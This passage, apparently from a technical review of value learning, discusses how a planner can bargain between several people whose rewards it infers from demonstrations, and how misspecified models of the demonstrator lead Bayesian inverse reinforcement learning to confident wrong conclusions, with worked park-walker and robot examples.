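At α = 0.95, this rejects the plan with gains of 10 or −1 and accepts both x and y. It doesn't depend on the units, because multiplying a gain by a positive number never changes its sign. But it closely resembles value at risk, so it too ignores the size of the losses in the tail and is hard to use for planning in large problems. It also protects a group less well than it protects each member. If ten people each have a 95 per cent chance of gaining, and the planner's errors about them are independent, there is only a 60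 per cent chance that all ten gain.

The planner still has to rank the plans that pass. One solution, borrowed in part from Kalai and Smorodinsky, is to divide each gain by the largest gain available to that person under the same sample. The planner then counts any fraction below, say, 1 per cent as 1 per cent, and averages the logs over all the samples. Leaving out the samples without a gain would make a plan look better when its worst sample turned into a loss. The average would also depend on the units again, because different plans would leave out different samples. With this 1 per cent floor, the result doesn't depend on the units or zero point of each person's reward scale, and one bad sample in a thousand lowers a plan's score by at most about 0.005. Someone has to justify the choice of floor, because it makes every loss count the same, however large.

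If the people involved know their own rewards, the planner can avoid much of this by asking them whether they prefer the plan to no deal. They only need to answer yes or no, without stating how much they gain.

### What happens without a deal

For the robot, the disagreement point is simply that it stays in its shed. The value of that outcome to each person still depends on the unknown reward, so the planner has to compute v_i and d_i under the same reward sample. If it took d_i from the posterior mean instead, the arbitrary zero of each sample would no longer cancel in v_i − d_i.

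The choice of disagreement point has a large effect on the deal. Suppose the neighbours are dividing 10 hours of the robot's time and each values every hour equally. If neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's solution is 5 hours each. If Person 1 could get the equivalent of 4 hours elsewhere, the solution splits only the remaining 6 hours equally, so Person 1 gets 4 + 3 = 7 hours and Person 2 gets 3. A planner that assumes a disagreement point people never agreed on is therefore making much of the decision for them.

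Sometimes nobody yet knows what would happen without a deal. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) studies this case when the set of deals is known, and derives a family of solutions that includes Nash's and the egalitarian one, which gives everyone equal gains. The timing of an agreement may matter here. Suppose the possible deals have returns of (9, 3), (7, 7) and (3, 9), with no mixtures allowed, and the fallback will turn out to be (6, 0) or (0, 6) with equal probability. If the parties wait until they know the fallback, Nash's rule selects (9, 3) in the first case and (3, 9) in the second, so each expects 6. If they settle now, using the average fallback of (3, 3), the rule selects (7, 7), so both do better by agreeing before they learn who has the stronger position.

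Learning more about what they value can instead help both parties to a bargain. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers two parties who bargain over a good that they first treat as a single bundle, and who then refine their values by recognising that it has several dimensions. The paper proves that this refinement raises both parties' expected payoffs if they weight the dimensions differently and if each party's original valuation of the bundle was right on average. In the extreme case, where each party cares about a different dimension, Nash's solution changes from giving each party half of the bundle to giving each party everything it wants, which doubles both payoffs.

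The two examples suggest different questions for a planner that can gather more demonstrations. Learning that people want different things makes better deals possible, while learning who would do better without a deal mostly changes how the parties divide the gains and removes their chance to insure each other.

### People who know their own rewards

The economic theory of bargaining under incomplete information describes a different kind of uncertainty, in which each party knows its own utility function and is unsure only about the other's. A party's possible utility functions are called its types.

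Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, model the negotiation as a game. They select the point that maximises a generalised Nash product among the payoffs that the game's stable equilibria can produce and mixtures of those payoffs. This product raises each type's gain to the power of that type's probability. Its logarithm is the expected sum of log gains, as in the third procedure, but with types in place of posterior samples.

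Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, starts from three axioms instead. Probability invariance means, roughly, that only the product of a party's beliefs about the other and its own utilities matters, because its choices can't reveal the two separately. Extension is a form of contraction independence. Under random dictatorship, if it would be efficient to toss a coin for who dictates the terms, then that coin toss is a solution.

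In these theories a deal can depend on what the parties reveal, while a single plan for all posterior samples can't. In the robot example, Person 2 prefers x under the first reward function and y under the second, and Person 1 gains 4 either way. If Person 2 knows which reward function is true, the planner should let Person 2 choose. Person 2's mean gain is then 6.5, compared with 5 if the plan is always x and 4 if it is always y, and Person 2 has no reason to lie.

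People often have a reason to lie when the other party's gain depends on the choice. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the tariff negotiation. Suppose each side declares a utility function and Nash's rule sets the tariff. The candidate country, which wants a high tariff, can declare t, as if it didn't mind risk, or √t, as if it did. The Union can likewise declare 1 − t or √(1 − t).

| Tariff under Nash's rule | Union declares 1 − t | Union declares √(1 − t) |
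|---|---|---|
| Candidate declares t | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Candidate declares √t | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The candidate gets a higher tariff by declaring t, whatever the Union does, and the Union gets a lower one by declaring 1 − t. Both therefore act as if they didn't mind risk, even if they do.

A better bargaining rule cannot remove the problem altogether. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) recalls a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980 for choices among three or more outcomes. If a rule always makes honesty the best policy and never selects an outcome that someone could improve on without harming anyone else, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws a person by lot and gives them their favourite outcome. Nash's solution is efficient and usually selects a compromise, so it must sometimes reward dishonesty.

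These results concern declared utilities. Demonstrations are harder to fake, because the demonstrator has to live with the behaviour. But someone who knows that a planner is watching may still find it worthwhile to pretend. In the division of 10 hours, Person 1 could act fairly content without the robot for a few weeks. If the planner inferred a fallback worth 4 hours, Person 1 would get 7 hours instead of 5 every week from then on. If Person 2 did the same, each would get 5 hours again, and both would have wasted the effort. If each appeared to have a fallback worth 6 hours, the planner would conclude that no deal could benefit them both.

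As with range rescaling, people can gain by pretending to dislike a compromise. In bargaining, they can also gain by lying about the fallback, so a planner should look for independent evidence on both.

When a decision recurs, the planner can charge people tokens for what they claim. Elokda and colleagues propose giving drivers tokens that they can bid for a fast lane but can't sell. Winning bidders pay in tokens, which the system redistributes at the end of each day. Drivers who exaggerate their hurry today then have fewer tokens for a day when they really are in a hurry. Elokda and colleagues show that, under natural conditions, the resulting equilibrium maximises long-run Nash welfare, the product of the users' long-run rewards. They prefer this measure to a sum because different people's urgency may not be comparable.

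### What people regard as a good compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgements fit the product or the sum. Participants in the United States read about three proposals from a health department and chose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals cut the price of a medical visit by these amounts:

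| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum, and the third has the highest product. Moore and colleagues showed some participants a chart in which area represented the sum, some a chart in which volume represented the product, and others both charts or neither. In each condition, they collected 216 answers to scenarios in which the two rules disagreed.

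| Charts shown | Highest product | Highest sum | Remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |

Participants strongly preferred the product even when the chart favoured the sum. They also preferred it to a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty, and to a rule that maximises the lowest outcome. Participants who saw no charts gave less reliable answers. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of them chose it, compared with 64 to 76 per cent of those who saw charts.

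The result depends on where the scenarios put zero. Moore and colleagues multiplied the outcomes themselves, so an outcome of 1 counted as almost nothing and a proposal that gave a group 1 nearly always lost. If every proposal gave every group another $100, and we still counted from zero, the second proposal would have the highest product as well as the highest sum. The study therefore shows that people dislike leaving a group with almost no gain, at least when gains start from zero. It doesn't test scale invariance, because all the groups' outcomes were in the same unit. It also doesn't show which of the three procedures people would prefer for uncertain rewards, because every outcome was certain.

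The rules don't disagree often. They disagreed in 0.8 per cent of the scenarios from which Moore and colleagues drew these questions, and in 17 per cent when outcomes could take any value from 1 to 101. In existing data sets, they disagreed on 15 per cent of a collection of everyday moral dilemmas and 0.7 per cent of choices about how a self-driving car should crash.

### Bargaining conflicts with expected utility

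Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that a planner cannot rank all options, including lotteries, in a way that both follows expected utility theory and matches Nash's solution in every bargaining problem with a convex set of returns. The same holds for Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. The ranking matches a solution if a lottery comes top exactly when the solution selects that lottery's list of returns.

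The proof uses a single prize that only one of two people can have. Giving it to Person 1 yields returns of (1, 0), giving it to Person 2 yields (0, 1), and no deal yields (0, 0). Both solutions treat the two people alike, so they select (0.5, 0.5), the expected returns of a coin toss. The planner must therefore rank the toss strictly above giving the prize to Person 1. Since the toss gives Person 1 the prize half the time, a planner that maximizes expected utility can prefer the toss only if it prefers giving the prize to Person 2 over giving it to Person 1. By the same argument with the two people swapped, it must also prefer giving the prize to Person 1 over giving it to Person 2, which is a contradiction.

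Peitler and Schlag call the result "well known" and trace it to work from the 1960s onwards. It is the counterpart of the indifference to such coin tosses that follows from Harsanyi's theorem. Nash's solution maximises a weighted sum in each problem, with weights of 1 divided by each person's gain, but the weights change from one problem to the next. In the prize example the weights are equal, so the weighted sum is the same for the coin toss as for either of its outcomes.

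A planner that uses Nash's solution has to commit to its plan. Suppose the coin awards the prize to Person 1 and the planner then re-solves the bargaining problem. It will toss again instead of handing over the prize, and keep tossing for as long as it replans. A robot that recalculates its policy at every step would have this problem unless it kept a record of the original deal and what each person had already received.

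Peitler and Schlag would keep expected utility but drop the product. They would instead maximise the sum of the fractions that Kalai and Smorodinsky equalise, which is relative utilitarianism limited to deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal. In the tariff negotiation, this gives a tariff of 0.25, with gains of 0.75 for the Union and 0.5 for the candidate. A planner could apply the rule to every posterior sample and average the results. In the robot example, y then scores higher than its rival, 1.72 to 1.63, whatever the unit of each sample, and no single sample can rule out a plan. But the rule lacks the product's protection against one-sided deals, because it ranks giving one person the whole prize as highly as tossing a coin for it.

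## What if the posterior itself is wrong?

All the planning methods so far protect only against reward functions that the posterior gives some weight. A posterior can give almost no weight to the true reward if the demonstrator doesn't choose as the model assumes, if the true reward depends on something the model leaves out, or if an approximate computation goes wrong.

### How more data can make it worse

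In the park example, crossing may be worth +2, 0 or −4, the detour is worth −1, and the learner assumes a beta of 1. Suppose the true value of crossing is −4 because the lawn is newly seeded, but the walker overlooks the sign on 68 per cent of mornings and then acts as if crossing were worth +2. Overall, the walker crosses on two thirds of mornings.

For any two candidate rewards A and B, n observed actions change the posterior odds as follows:

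log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + n × average of log [P(a | A) / P(a | B)]

As n grows, the average approaches a fixed number that depends on the walker's real behaviour. If that number is positive, the odds in favour of A grow exponentially. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate whose predictions come closest to the real behaviour, even if that candidate is false. A value of −4 predicts crossing on 5 per cent of mornings, 0 predicts 73 per cent and +2 predicts 95 per cent, so the posterior concentrates on 0.

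| Trips (two thirds of them crossings) | +2 | 0 | −4 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 76% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 8% | 92% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 1 in 20 million |

Cautious planning doesn't help here. After three trips, the CVaR of crossing over the worst 5 per cent is −0.91, which is better than the detour's −1, so BROIL crosses at every λ. After twelve trips, the chance that a thousand posterior samples include the true value is only about one in 20,000, so a maximin planner almost certainly crosses too.

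A missing feature can produce the same record. Suppose the walker is perfectly Boltzmann-rational, but crossing is worth +2 on dry grass and −4 on wet grass, and the grass is wet on 32 per cent of mornings. A learner whose model omits the weather again becomes nearly certain that crossing is worth 0, which is wrong every morning. The best policy for this walker is to cross only when the grass is dry, whereas the best policy for the walker who overlooks the sign is never to cross.

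Either mistake is hard to detect from the record. The gap between 67 and 73 per cent reaches two standard deviations only after about 190 trips, long after the learner has become certain. If the learner allowed any value for crossing, −0.31 would predict exactly two thirds and there would be no gap.

### When beta is wrong

Suppose another walker crosses on 19 mornings out of 20. With a beta of 1, the posterior probability that crossing is worth +2 is 96 per cent. With a beta of 3, the posterior probability that crossing is worth 0 is 99 per cent, because such a reliable walker would almost never take the detour if crossing were worth +2. If the walker could also stay at home for a reward of 1, a planner would choose to cross in the first case and to stay at home in the second.

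This only seems to conflict with a result that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, take from their earlier work. If beta is the only thing wrong with a Boltzmann model, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. That result requires rewards whose scale can change, and the rewards in the park are limited to a fixed list of values.

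Brown and colleagues also fixed the scale in their BROIL experiments by giving every sampled set of reward weights a length of 1. They used a beta of 10, which they call relatively small. With that beta, the risk-averse policy based on returns departed from the demonstrator's action in one state of the grid of red and white cells, because the posterior allowed for occasional mistakes. The policy matched every demonstrated action when beta was large. They also report "very similar results" for a range of betas, so the choice may have mattered little beyond that state. Whether the departure was an improvement depends on whether the demonstrator had made a mistake there, which the learner could judge only from the beta it was given.

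No value of beta can represent a mistake that always goes in the same direction. Suppose a reward of 1 is two steps away and a reward of 10 is eight steps away, with γ = 0.9. A demonstrator who looks only four steps ahead goes to the nearer one. A learner that assumes near-perfect planning concludes that the farther reward is worth less than about 1.9, because a near-perfect planner would have gone to the farther reward if it were worth more.

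*Human irrationality* (2021) tested such cases in random environments and a driving task with simulated demonstrators. In these tests, a wrong model of the demonstrator's irrationality was a bigger problem than the irrationality itself. When the learner knew the type of irrationality, the demonstrations were sometimes more informative than rational ones. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a beta of 10 did far more damage than the differences between the types of irrationality.

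### What calibration tests can show

A posterior is calibrated if, for example, its 90 per cent intervals contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. Bajgar and colleagues checked this in 2026 on their 100 random grids:

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Log density of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
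| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

The last column matters because calibration alone is easy to achieve. The true rewards came from nearly the same distribution as the learner's prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations would also have been roughly calibrated, but with much wider intervals. Log density penalises intervals that are needlessly wide as well as intervals that miss the truth.

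AVRIL's result depends on a setting that controls how tightly its rewards must agree with its action values. If the setting is too low, the posterior returns to the prior, and if it is too high, the posterior shrinks towards a point estimate. Bajgar and colleagues chose the value that brought AVRIL's posterior closest to the reference posterior on ten separate grids, but AVRIL was still overconfident.

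These figures test only the computation. The simulated demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, as QVIRL assumes, so they don't show how often its intervals would contain a person's reward. People do behave differently, and Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models.

In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) raise another concern about computation. They argue that a likelihood built from action values may lead to invalid updates, so the posterior may never settle in the right region. This applies most clearly to the original formula, which leaves out the sum over actions and so doesn't give proper probabilities. Including the sum makes the update follow Bayes' theorem, but the model may still not describe the demonstrator.

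### How large an error can a small mistake cause?

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

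Potential shaping shows why. A learner that assumes a discount factor of γ₁ can't detect an addition of γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If the correct factor is γ₂, we can split this addition into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is harmless under γ₂, but the last term is a real reward for reaching s′. With γ₁ = 0.91, γ₂ = 0.90 and a potential of 1,000, this reward is 10 points.

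A third theorem shows that very different rewards can produce nearly identical policies in every model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. A tiny error in the observed policy can therefore lead the learner to infer a completely different reward, and such errors are unavoidable when the learner sees only a sample of behaviour.

These are worst cases over very large sets of reward functions. A prior that keeps all rewards between −1 and 1 would exclude the example's potential of 1,000, which adds or subtracts hundreds of points at some steps. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards could help, but only if the true reward remains in the set.

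Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too show that small biases, chosen to do the most harm, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they also show that under certain assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model is worthwhile. Their experiments on simulated and human data support this. Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that many of the results rely on a further technical condition that may not hold in practice. A prior can single out one reward, but where the data don't distinguish between rewards, the guarantee then depends on how accurate the prior is.

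### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that we can't avoid a wrong model of the demonstrator by learning the model and the reward together from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a decision procedure that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure would produce that behaviour from that reward function. In the park example, crossing on two thirds of mornings fits a Boltzmann-rational walker who values crossing at −0.31, a walker who values it at −4 but overlooks the sign, and a walker who avoids wet grass.

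The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the decision procedure, and show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves as observed.
- The person greedily maximises a reward of 1 for each action they were going to take anyway.
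- The person does as badly as possible under the opposite of that reward.

A realistic account of human error needs a much longer program, which would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against the realistic account. Simplicity also doesn't settle whether a person wants something or its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the decision procedure leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

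The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry. A beta of 1 with rewards of +2 and −1 predicts the same choices as a beta of −1 with rewards of −2 and +1. If the prior treats every reward and its reverse alike, and positive and negative betas alike, the posterior mean of every reward stays at zero however many trips the learner sees. Practitioners avoid this by assuming that beta is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative because no observation of behaviour can establish it. The assumption is hard to doubt, but it determines only the direction of the reward, and the learner still can't tell whether the walker overlooked the sign.

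In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a stronger assumption, resource rationality, under which people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner can express this as a prior that favours decision procedures with realistic limits on computation. Under this prior, a walker might plausibly miss a sign sometimes but would be very unlikely to systematically pursue the opposite of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. The assumption may well exclude the absurd explanations, but the learner would still need evidence about what this walker had noticed.

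### If there is no fixed reward to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether people have a reward function. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and that some values have no common scale. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good.

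Behaviour can distinguish being unable to compare two options from being indifferent between them. Suppose a person picks each of two countries half the time. A learner that assumes a beta of 1 infers that their rewards are equal, and predicts that adding 1 point to one country's reward would raise its share of choices to 73 per cent. A person who can't compare the two might still choose each half the time after that change.

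Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the claim some defenders make for reward functions, that they can describe any task an intelligent agent can accomplish, holds only if each state includes all the relevant history. Otherwise, a reward can't express the wish to keep a promise. Designers can sometimes solve this by adding the promise to the state, but that doesn't work for values that have no common scale, because giving each option a single number always ranks one above the other or makes them equal.

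If the person has no fixed reward, the posterior is a distribution over summaries of their choices in situations like the recorded ones. It narrows as data accumulate even if the person remains torn, so its width doesn't measure their indecision. Regret then measures loss relative to one of these summaries. Such a summary may be good enough for copying a skill. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation doesn't require the true reward, only one that helps to reproduce the behaviour.

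Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. Parking a car is probably such a task, unlike choosing a country. For harder choices they suggest representations that leave some options unranked, such as a range of utilities for each option. A planner could then act when the ranges don't overlap and ask the person when they do, whereas averaging over a posterior would hide the overlap.

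### Keeping doubt about the model

The simplest remedy is to infer beta along with the reward. Suppose betas of 1 and 3 are equally likely beforehand for the walker who crosses on 19 mornings out of 20. The posterior probability is then 49 per cent for +2 and 51 per cent for 0, instead of near certainty about one or the other. More trips won't resolve this, because the two explanations predict the same choices. The learner needs choices with known stakes. If one option is known to be 1 point better, a walker picks it 73 per cent of the time with a beta of 1 and 95 per cent of the time with a beta of 3.

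A learner can also allow for occasional lapses. If it assumes that beta is 3 and that the walker chooses at random on one morning in ten, the probability of +2 after the same 20 trips rises from less than 1 per cent to 56 per cent, because a single detour no longer counts so heavily against +2. Brown and colleagues mention a 2014 method that makes the posterior robust to a small number of bad demonstrations, and note that BROIL can plan with such a posterior. Allowing for lapses helps with rare mistakes, but not when the walker overlooks a sign on most mornings.

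Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so each observation counts for less. With η = 0.25, twelve trips in the first example count as three, and the true value of −4 has a probability of 1.1 per cent instead of one in 20 million. But the tempered posterior still converges to the same wrong reward, only more slowly. After 48 trips, it is as wrong as the ordinary posterior was after twelve.

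A planner can instead prepare for a whole neighbourhood of posteriors. CVaR already does this, because it equals the lowest expected return under any distribution that makes no reward more than 1/(1 − α) times as probable as the posterior does. A 5 per cent tail therefore protects the planner if the posterior understates the probability of bad rewards by a factor of up to 20. That factor raises the probability of −4 from 1.1 to 23 per cent after three trips, but only to one in a million after twelve.

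Doubt about the model should not shrink just because data accumulate under that model. One way to keep it constant is to reserve a fixed probability ε for the possibility that the model is wrong, and to assume the worst allowed reward in that case:

(1 − ε) × expected return under the posterior + ε × lowest return under any allowed reward

After twelve trips, this planner takes the detour if ε is above about 0.25. That is a lot of doubt, but a user can at least discuss it, and the threshold hardly changes with further trips. The list of allowed rewards must come from the prior, because the posterior samples will no longer include the −4. None of these methods can supply a missing feature. If the model doesn't include the weather, reweighting its rewards can't produce a plan that crosses only on dry mornings.

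The more ambitious remedy is to improve the model of the demonstrator. Mandyam and colleagues estimate the likelihood from demonstrations by other agents whose rewards are known, and prove that their posterior converges on rewards equivalent to the true one. The method still requires those agents to choose in the same way as the person of interest. They suggest using simulated agents that follow optimal policies, but such agents would not make the human errors that cause the posterior to be wrong. Data from people playing games for known payments would come closer to meeting the requirement.

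### Testing predictions on new behaviour

Nobody can check a posterior against a person's true reward, but researchers can check its predictions against actions the learner hasn't seen. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues did this for two Atari games, using 20 demonstrations from a trained program. On Pong, they compared QVIRL with AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a point estimate of the action values.

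| Method | Game score | Log-likelihood of held-out actions |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 |

Three of the methods played about equally well, but QVIRL predicted the held-out actions far better, so a high score doesn't show that a learner has a good model of the demonstrator. The comparison favours QVIRL somewhat, because only its likelihood accounts for uncertainty about the action values. If the table shows averages per action, no method, including QVIRL, beat guessing evenly among the six actions Pong normally offers, which gives a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action.

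Good predictions under unchanged conditions can't distinguish between explanations that imply the same behaviour. A value of −0.31 for crossing would pass any test of how often the walker crosses. Sorting the trips by weather would expose the missing feature, since the crossings would fall mostly on dry mornings. To find out whether the walker overlooks the sign, someone has to change the situation, for example by mentioning the state of the lawn each morning. Crossings would fall to 5 per cent if the walker had been missing the sign, and stay near two thirds if crossing is worth −0.31. This test assumes that the reminder informs the walker without pressuring them, which is easier to judge than whether beta is 1 or 3.
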